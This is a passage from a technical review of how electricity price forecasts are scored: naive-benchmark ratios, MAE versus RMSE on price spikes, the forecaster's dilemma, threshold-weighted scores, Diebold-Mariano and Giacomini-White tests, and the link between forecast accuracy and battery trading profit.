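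El Mahtout and Ziel's results allow a partial check of this explanation. Their mixed naive forecast had an error of about 36.5 euros from January 2023 to January 2025. By Ben Amor and Ziel's figures, using last week's price alone gave an error of 33.0 euros over almost exactly the same days. The more recent prices had no advantage in those calmer years, which must be true if the explanation is right.

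But the result is odd, because the mixed forecast was clearly more accurate in the Nordic data. One of the two studies may contain an error in its benchmark calculation. The choice of divisor also affects the main results. El Mahtout and Ziel's best German model has a ratio of 0.32 with their own divisor and would have 0.35 with the other.

Less frequent retraining probably explains part of the rise in Ireland. Harkin and Liu fitted each model once and used it for the whole quarter, whereas the German models were retrained on new prices every day. Harkin and Liu propose rolling training for future research, and their results suggest that older data was making forecasts worse by the third quarter of 2022. In that quarter, the single neuron had an MAE of 37.15 euros when fitted on six months of data and 47.45 when fitted on a year. Three quarters earlier, the two versions had been almost equal,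 at 28.68 and 28.28.

If the market was changing so fast that including the older half of a year's data raised the error by more than a quarter, going three months without retraining must have raised it too. In a sample week from September 2022, the Irish models regularly forecast prices that were too high, an error that newer data could have corrected. If daily retraining had lowered the MAE by another 22%, as dropping the older half-year did, the rMAE for that quarter would have been 0.62, about the same as in 2020.

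This also casts doubt on Harkin and Liu's conclusion that one year of data works best. The longest history gave the most accurate forecasts in five of the 11 quarters, all before July 2021. One year was best in the next four quarters, and six months was best in the last, which suggests that the right length depended on how quickly prices were changing.

The Irish market itself may have changed in a way that made the naive forecast harder to beat. If gas sets the electricity price and changes little overnight, yesterday's electricity price already reflects most of the information in the gas price. Irish prices did become somewhat more persistent. The naive error was 53% of the standard deviation of prices in 2020 and 45% in 2022. If prices were normally distributed, the correlation between prices 24 hours apart would have risen from about 0.78 to 0.84.

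In the first-order autoregression described earlier, however, that change would raise the lowest possible ratio by less than 2%, so persistence of this simple kind has far too small an effect to explain a rise from 0.59 to 0.77.

The most convincing explanations are therefore the lag, mainly for Germany, and the lack of retraining, for Ireland. Testing them would require scoring daily retrained models in both countries against naive forecasts based on yesterday's prices and on last week's.

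### The mirror case in US inflation

Economists had seen the German pattern two decades earlier, when Stock and Watson found that errors shrank and ratios rose once US inflation had calmed down. In *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2006) found the same loss of advantage over naive forecasts for several measures of inflation and economic activity. It affected three statistical methods as well as the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff and of professional forecasters. A few badly chosen models are therefore unlikely to be the cause, because the professionals could use any model and any information they liked.

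Stock and Watson explained the change by modeling inflation as a slowly moving trend, where shocks last, plus noise that disappears by the next quarter. They estimated that shocks to the trend became much smaller after the early 1980s, while the noise changed far less.

A calculation shows why this hurts the ratio. Let p be the variance of the lasting shocks and q the variance of the noise. Stock and Watson's naive forecast was the average inflation rate of the past four quarters. For a forecast one quarter ahead, the expected squared errors are:

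Best forecast: q + [p + square root of (p² + 4pq)] / 2

Average of the past four quarters: 1.875p + 1.25q

Last quarter's value: p + 2q

The table uses invented values. The lasting shocks have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in the volatile period and 0.5 in the calm one, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both.

| | Volatile period | Calm period |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the best forecast | 2.41 | 1.28 |
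| RMSE of the four-quarter average | 2.96 | 1.31 |
| RMSE of last quarter's value | 2.45 | 1.50 |
| Lowest ratio against the four-quarter average | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Lowest ratio against last quarter's value | 0.99 | 0.85 |

In the calm period, the best forecast's error is almost half as large as before, but its advantage over the four-quarter average shrinks from 18% to 2%. This average reacts too slowly when the trend moves a lot, but when the trend hardly moves, it removes most of the noise and leaves little room for improvement. The ratio would therefore rise even for a forecaster who makes the best possible use of past inflation.

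In the last row, where the naive forecast is last quarter's value, the same forecaster's advantage instead grows from 1% to 15% in calm times, because that naive forecast follows the trend well but repeats all the noise. Calm times can therefore make a naive forecast harder or easier to beat, depending on which one is used.

Last week's electricity price, like the four-quarter average, is out of date when the price level or trend is changing fast. If the German crisis consisted largely of lasting shifts in the price of gas, a weekly naive forecast would have been unusually easy to beat in 2022 and harder to beat afterwards, as in the first of the two ratio rows. Yesterday's price would have been less out of date, so the Irish models, which were compared with it, had a benchmark that was harder to beat in the same crisis.

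## What a good ratio can hide about extreme prices

A model can have a low MASE or rMAE because it was accurate in ordinary hours, even if it predicted none of the extreme prices. Both metrics have this weakness because they are based on the MAE, and forecasting the median minimizes the expected MAE.

### Median and mean forecasts

Suppose the price in every hour is 50 euros with a probability of 95% and 1,000 euros with a probability of 5%, independently of all other hours. The median price is 50 euros and the mean is 97.5. Forecasting one or the other every time gives these expected absolute errors:

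Always 50: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 950 = 47.5

Always 97.5: 0.95 × 47.5 + 0.05 × 902.5 = 90.25

The naive forecast repeats an earlier price, so it is off by 950 euros whenever exactly one of the two prices is a spike. This happens with a probability of 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, so its mean absolute error is also 90.25 euros. The median forecast, which is constant and never predicts a spike, therefore has an rMAE of 0.53, while the mean forecast has one of 1.00. The MASE values would be the same if the training period came from the same market.

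Suppose another model can recognize risky hours, which make up a tenth of all hours and have a 40% probability of a spike. The probability in the remaining hours is 1.1%, so the overall probability is still 5%. The model forecasts the mean price for each kind of hour, which is 430 euros for risky hours and 61 euros for the rest.

| Forecast | MAE | rMAE | RMSE | RMSE / naive RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
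| Always 50 | 47.5 | 0.53 | 212 | 0.73 |
| Always 97.5 | 90.3 | 1.00 | 207 | 0.71 |
| 430 in risky hours, 61 in others | 64.4 | 0.71 | 175 | 0.60 |

The model that accounts for the spike risk has the lowest RMSE, but its rMAE is much worse than that of the constant forecast of 50 euros. Even in the risky hours, the probability of a spike is below one half, so the median price is still 50 euros. Tuning a model to the MAE favors forecasting a spike only when its probability exceeds one half.

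Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, explains that forecasters who know in advance which error measure will apply can issue the best forecast for that measure. For example, forecasting the mean minimizes the expected squared error.

Squared errors can instead hide poor accuracy in ordinary hours. Always forecasting 97.5 euros is wrong by 47.5 euros in 95% of hours, yet it has a slightly lower RMSE than always forecasting 50, because the spikes dominate the RMSE.

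Electricity researchers disagree about which error measure to prioritize. Lago and colleagues prefer absolute errors, but *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025) uses the RMSE as its main metric because the mean is usually what matters in markets. The mean is the better guide when profit is proportional to the price itself. Suppose a battery owner can sell either in the uncertain hour or in another hour at a guaranteed 60 euros. An owner relying on the median forecast of 50 would choose the guaranteed price, but selling in the uncertain hour would earn 37.5 euros more on average. The median suits someone who pays a penalty proportional to the size of the error in either direction.

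The same conflict appeared in a study of Australian price spikes, *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which forecast how many minutes of the next hour would have prices above 600 Australian dollars. Always forecasting zero minutes gave an MAE at least 16% lower than any of the study's three models did, but a mean squared error 17% to 26% higher. The test period contained only five spikes, so the exact percentages mean little, but the reversal matches the calculation above.

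### Nine models on Australian prices

*Deep Time-Series Models Meet Volatility* (Gani, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in all five regions of Australia's National Electricity Market, where prices can be far more extreme than in Europe. In New South Wales, the median half-hourly price in the paper's data was 83 Australian dollars, the mean was 116 and the maximum was 17,500.

The study used prices from January 2023 to June 2025 and kept the last six months for testing. Three models were of types common in electricity forecasting, and six were newer designs for time series in general. The models received past prices, plus calendar information in some cases, but no forecasts of demand or wind. They forecast the next 24 or 48 hours at once, and the benchmark was the price from a week earlier.

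The rMAE ranged from 0.69 to 1.15, with both extremes in Queensland. Only four of the 90 combinations of model, region and horizon had an rMAE above 1, all of them in Queensland. Gani and colleagues describe such results as worse than the naive benchmark, which is true of the absolute errors. But they trained all nine models to predict the mean, by minimizing squared errors. In the invented market above, a correct forecast of the mean had an rMAE of 1.00.

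Tasmania shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The table gives four of the nine models there, forecasting 24 hours ahead.

| Model | MAE | rMAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 46.1 | 0.69 | 297.8 |
| TimeXer | 46.8 | 0.70 | 296.6 |
| Transformer | 48.3 | 0.73 | 299.3 |
| DLinear | 53.8 | 0.81 | 296.0 |

DLinear, a simple linear model, had the best RMSE of the nine models but the worst MAE, 17% higher than Mamba's. Its RMSE doesn't show that it forecasts spikes well, because it was only 0.6% lower than Mamba's and the nine RMSEs differ by barely 1%.

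A few huge errors that all the models share would explain why the RMSEs are so similar. The test period has 8,688 half-hours, and missing three of them by 16,000 dollars each would produce an RMSE of 297 even if every other forecast were perfect. If Mamba's errors arose this way, forecasting 100 dollars more in each of those three half-hours would have matched DLinear's RMSE, though all the models would still have missed the spikes almost completely.

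Gani and colleagues also scored the models on only the highest 5% and lowest 5% of prices. On those prices, the 24-hour MAE ranged from 330 dollars for TimeXer to 371 for DLinear, compared with regional averages of 70 to 83 dollars for all prices. If these extremes made up a tenth of the half-hours, they accounted for nearly half of the total absolute error and almost all of the squared error.

TimeXer had the lowest MAE on the extreme prices, although four models had a lower MAE overall. With the extremes removed, TimeXer's MAE is about 44 dollars and Mamba's is about 40. Someone worried about extreme prices might choose TimeXer, but judging models on prices selected by how they turned out is risky.

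### The forecaster's dilemma

In the invented market, a forecast of 1,000 euros for every hour would be perfect on the spikes alone, but its MAE over all hours would be 902.5 euros. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that any evaluation restricted to extreme outcomes has this problem, since a forecaster who expects such an evaluation does best by exaggerating.

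Each of the 10,000 simulated outcomes is the sum of a part that a well-informed forecaster knows and an unpredictable part with twice the variance. The "perfect" forecast is the known part. The "extremist" forecast always adds 2.5 to it, which is 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

| Forecast | MAE, all outcomes | MAE, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always the long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
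| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist has by far the worst MAE over all outcomes and the best on the highest 5%. Most of the highest outcomes are partly due to a large unpredictable part, so even the best possible forecast is too low for them on average. (Lerch and colleagues abbreviate the MAE in the last column as "rMAE", for *restricted* MAE, which has nothing to do with the relative MAE.)

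The same selection gave odd results for US inflation between 1985 and 2011. Lerch and colleagues scored four models with the CRPS, which evaluates whole probability distributions and was also used in GIFT-Eval. Over all quarters, each model forecast the current quarter more accurately than the quarter a year ahead. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, all four appeared to be more accurate a year ahead.

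Electricity researchers also select the intervals they evaluate by outcome. Lin and colleagues describe a test by Huang and colleagues of whether news articles improve Australian electricity price forecasts. Over all intervals in 22 days of May 2024, the improvement was indistinguishable from zero. It was distinguishable from zero in intervals where the price turned out to be above 100 dollars, but a model that simply forecasts higher prices would also be more accurate in those intervals.

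Gani and colleagues reduced this risk by combining the highest and lowest prices, because a model that is always too high gains on the highest prices and loses on the lowest. But a model that exaggerates every movement could gain on both. TimeXer's overall MAE was reasonably good, so it can't have exaggerated wildly, but its lead on extreme prices could still come partly from exaggeration rather than skill.

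The dilemma is weaker when outcomes are easier to predict. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the perfect forecast also scored best on extreme outcomes when a large enough part of the outcome was known in advance. Price spikes caused by sudden power plant failures are hard to predict, so the dilemma is stronger for them.

### Choosing the hours beforehand

A safer way to study risky periods is to select them by something known before the forecast, such as low expected wind or a shortage of reserve capacity. The sample then includes calm hours in which a spike was likely but didn't happen, so false alarms count too. Gani and colleagues selected periods by time of day, scoring each half-hour separately. In Queensland, all the models' errors peaked between about 4 and 8:30 p.m., when solar output falls and demand rises.

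Cases can also be selected using the forecasts themselves, which Lerch and colleagues consider sound in principle. But Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, shows how forecasters could exploit this. In his example, a weather agency compares forecasting systems A and B on heavy rain only, and B has access to A's forecast before issuing its own.

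| Hours that count | How a system could exploit the rule |
|---|---|
| Actual rain of at least 20 mm | B forecasts what it would expect if heavy rain were certain |
| Either forecast at least 20 mm | B forecasts exactly 20 mm when it expects this to beat A, so that the hour counts |
| Either forecast or the actual rain at least 20 mm | B forecasts 19.9 mm in some hours, which then count only if heavy rain falls |
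| A's forecast at least 20 mm | A never forecasts more than 19.9 mm, so no hour counts |

Selecting hours by a criterion that neither forecaster controls avoids these tricks. The ratio to a naive forecast can still mislead, because the criterion may affect the naive forecast's error. If an analyst of the invented market selects the hours in which the naive forecast repeats a spike, the naive error is 902.5 euros, and a forecast that is always 50 has a ratio of 0.05. Comparing the MAEs of two real models in the selected hours avoids this problem.

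### Scores that emphasize extreme prices

Another approach keeps every hour but counts only the part of each error that lies above a threshold. For absolute errors, Taggart's method comes down to raising every price and forecast below the threshold a to a before taking the difference:

Upper part of the absolute error = |max(ŷ, a) − max(y, a)|

With a threshold of 300 euros, if the forecast is 50 euros and the actual price is 1,000, the upper part of the error is 700 euros and the lower part is 250. Both parts are the same if the forecast is 1,000 and the price is 50, so a false alarm counts as much as a missed spike.

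Taggart splits the squared error in a similar way. Its upper part depends on which of the two numbers is above the threshold:

| Above the threshold | Upper part of the squared error |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Price only | (y − a)² |
| Forecast only | (ŷ − a)² + 2(ŷ − a)(a − y) |
| Both | (y − ŷ)² |

The next table applies both scores to the invented market and compares them with the unsafe method of scoring only the spikes.

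| Forecast | MAE in spike hours only | Upper part, absolute | Upper part, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 950 | 35 | 24,500 |
| 430 in risky hours, 61 in others | 644 | 37.6 | 22,810 |
| Always 1,000 | 0 | 665 | 798,000 |

The forecaster who always predicts a spike does poorly under both of Taggart's scores. But the constant forecast of 50 still ranks first under the absolute version, because that score, like the MAE, is lowest when the forecast is the median. The model that recognizes risky hours gets credit for it only under the squared version. An analyst who wants to reward warnings of unlikely spikes therefore needs either a score suited to the mean or a forecast of probabilities.

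Lerch and colleagues recommend a version of the CRPS that gives more weight to a chosen range of outcomes and doesn't reward exaggerated forecasts. But in their simulations, weighted scores of this kind were often no better than ordinary ones at detecting the more accurate forecast. If the range starts at a threshold so high that no outcome reaches it, the forecast that gives extreme outcomes the lower probability gets the better score, even if that probability is far too low.

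The Brier score is a common measure for forecasts of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a spike will occur. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the spike occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. In the invented market, a forecaster who always gives a probability of zero scores 0.050, and one who always gives 5% scores 0.0475. One who warns of spikes by giving 40% in risky hours and 1.1% in the others does better, scoring 0.034.

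In a November 2026 study, Lin and colleagues used the Brier score to test whether a language model that reads the market operator's notices could improve forecasts of when a price above 600 dollars would start. From mid-August to mid-October 2026, the notices made the score 0.09% worse for forecasts of the next hour. For forecasts of the next 24 hours, they improved it by 0.37%, with a 95% range from −9.7% to +1.4%.

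The 30,720 forecasts for each horizon covered only five spikes, which began on three days. Lin and colleagues calculated the 24-hour range by resampling blocks of three days, and just two of the 22 blocks contained the start of a spike or the day before one. Having so few spikes limits even a score designed for them. With alarm thresholds set in advance, their main numerical model detected one of the five spikes and gave six false alarms. An alarm based on the operator's own five-minute forecasts detected two and gave 23 false alarms.

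### Testing whether the difference is due to chance

A ratio below 1 also isn't evidence of skill by itself, because one of two equally good forecasts will almost always have the smaller error in a given test period. Lago and colleagues complain that most electricity studies compare error metrics without testing whether the difference could be due to chance. They recommend the Diebold-Mariano test, which can compare a model with the naive forecast as follows:

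1. For each day, average the absolute errors of each forecast over the 24 hours.
2. Subtract the model's daily error from the naive forecast's, so that a positive difference means the model was better.
3. Calculate the average and the standard deviation of these differences over all N days.
4. Calculate the test statistic:

DM = square root of N × (average difference / standard deviation)

If the two forecasts are equally accurate in the long run, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A value above 1.64 would then occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so forecasters usually call it significant.

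Lago and colleagues use one difference per day because the auction sets all 24 prices together, so the errors within a day are related. Treating them as 24 separate pieces of evidence would make the result look more certain than it is. Another option is a separate test for each hour of the day.

Suppose the naive forecast's mean absolute error is 40 euros and the model's is 38, so the rMAE is 0.95. If the daily differences between their errors have a standard deviation of 10 euros, the Diebold-Mariano (DM) statistic is 1.0 after 25 days and 2.0 after 100. If the forecasts were equally accurate, a statistic at least this high would occur about 16% of the time in the shorter test and 2% in the longer one, so only the longer test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the same rMAE.

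Picking the best of many models weakens the evidence that it beats the naive forecast. In the Irish study, the best of 33 candidates had a ratio of 0.95 in spring 2022. If all 33 were exactly as good as the naive forecast and their results were independent, there would be an 82% chance that at least one would pass the test at the 5% level. Real candidates resemble one another, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

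Volatile days can change the result unexpectedly. The table shows the same 100 days as above, with one replaced by an extreme day.

| Extreme day | Average difference | Standard deviation | DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Model better by 200 euros | 4.0 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Model worse by 200 euros | 0.0 | 22 | 0.0 |

A day on which the model is better by 200 euros doubles its average lead but more than doubles the standard deviation, so the result becomes less significant. As that day becomes more extreme, the DM statistic approaches 1, so a single day can never produce a significant result. If k equally extreme days in the model's favour outweigh everything else, DM is about the square root of k, so three such days give about 1.7, which is enough for a significant result.

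But if those three days belong to one cold spell, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Lerch and colleagues describe versions of the test that correct for this by adding the covariances between neighbouring differences to the variance. For a one-year test period, one common version includes only covariances between days up to three days apart, so it may miss the similarity between days further apart in a crisis that lasts several weeks.

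The test also assumes that the average, the variance and the day-to-day similarity of the differences stay the same over the test period. A calm year followed by a crisis year breaks this assumption, so testing the two years separately is more informative.

The Giacomini-White test, also known as the conditional predictive ability test, asks in addition whether earlier information predicts which forecast will be better. With D(d) for the difference on day d, it fits this regression:

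D(d) = b₀ + b₁ × D(d−1) + error

The Giacomini-White test then checks whether b₀ and b₁ could both be zero. Without the term for the previous day, it is the Diebold-Mariano test. Suppose model A is better by 10 euros a day in calm spells, model B is better by 10 euros a day in volatile ones, and there are as many calm days as volatile ones. The average difference is zero, so the Diebold-Mariano test finds nothing. But if the spells last for weeks, yesterday's difference predicts today's, and the Giacomini-White test can detect this pattern. A forecaster could then use A in calm spells and B in volatile ones.

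Ben Amor and Ziel describe both tests as widely used in electricity forecasting. *Networked Spatial Effects in European Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) uses the Diebold-Mariano test alongside the MAE and RMSE.

### Why scaled errors suit the test

The normal distribution approximates DM well only if the differences have a finite mean and variance. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, by Philip Hans Franses, uses this condition to defend MASE. Scaled errors meet the condition whenever the absolute errors do, but percentage errors and ratios to single naive errors can fail it because their denominators can be arbitrarily close to zero.

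Franses checked this with simulated data in which two variables contributed equally to the outcome. One model used only the first variable and the other used only the second, so the models were equally good. He calculated the DM statistic from 1,000 forecasts and repeated this 10,000 times. With squared, absolute and scaled errors, the results followed the normal distribution. With percentage errors, the sMAPE and ratios to single naive errors, the results were far from normal, so the usual critical value of 1.64 would be wrong.

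Franses's version of the sMAPE fails here because it divides by the sum of the actual value and the forecast, which can be close to zero when the two have opposite signs. The version that Lago and colleagues use doesn't have this problem.

His argument also supports the rMAE, whose divisor is constant within a test period. It doesn't apply to a MASE whose training period moves forward every day, because the MASE's divisor then changes.

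### Accuracy and trading profit

A significantly lower error doesn't guarantee a higher profit. Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, produced 192 forecasts of German prices for 2020 to 2024. They simulated trading with two batteries, buying power in the hours with the lowest forecast prices and selling it in the hours with the highest. One battery charges fully in one hour and the other in three.

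They compared the forecasts' ranking by profit with their ranking by each of several measures, over periods of 365 days. A correlation of −1 between the two rankings would mean that a lower error always came with a higher profit.

| Measure | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| RMSE | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| Correlation of forecast and actual prices within a day | 0.80 | 0.89 |
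| Price lost by picking the wrong hours | −0.96 | −0.90 |

The rMAE would have the same correlation with profit as the MAE, since both rank the forecasts identically within each period. For the one-hour battery, the correlation between MAE and profit was about −0.45 in the first periods, which included 2020, and weakened to about −0.06 in 2021 as prices rose.

The MAE is a weak indicator of the battery's profit because it doesn't measure whether a forecast has the right shape. Maciejowska and colleagues give an example of two forecasts for one day that both have an MAE of 9 euros and an RMSE of 10. The battery earned 24.68 euros using one forecast and 0.16 euros using the other. The more profitable forecast was wrong by similar amounts in the same direction all day, so it still identified good hours for buying and selling.

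In 2022, the one-hour battery would have earned 134 euros a day per megawatt-hour with the most profitable forecast, 116 with the least profitable, and 143 if the owner had known all prices in advance.

Serafin and Nitka also found no relation in their German data between how much a model reduced the RMSE and how much it improved the profit per trade. The relation was more visible in Spain and New England. *Analysing the economic benefit of electricity price forecast in industrial load scheduling* similarly found that, for a coal-conveying plant that can shift its power use, the correlation between the rankings of forecast and actual prices indicated the savings better than the RMSE or the MAPE.

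Accuracy may still be useful despite these results. The 192 forecasts came from three related types of model with similar inputs, and small differences in the MAE may not predict profit well even if large ones do. The last measure in the table is almost a measure of profit itself, so its high correlation is unsurprising.

All these users can choose when to buy or sell. But a supplier who has to decide today whether to buy tomorrow's power at a fixed price needs to know the price level, so a forecast that gets the shape right and the level wrong could be costly. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), a review of the field, notes that there is no standard way to measure the economic value of forecasts.
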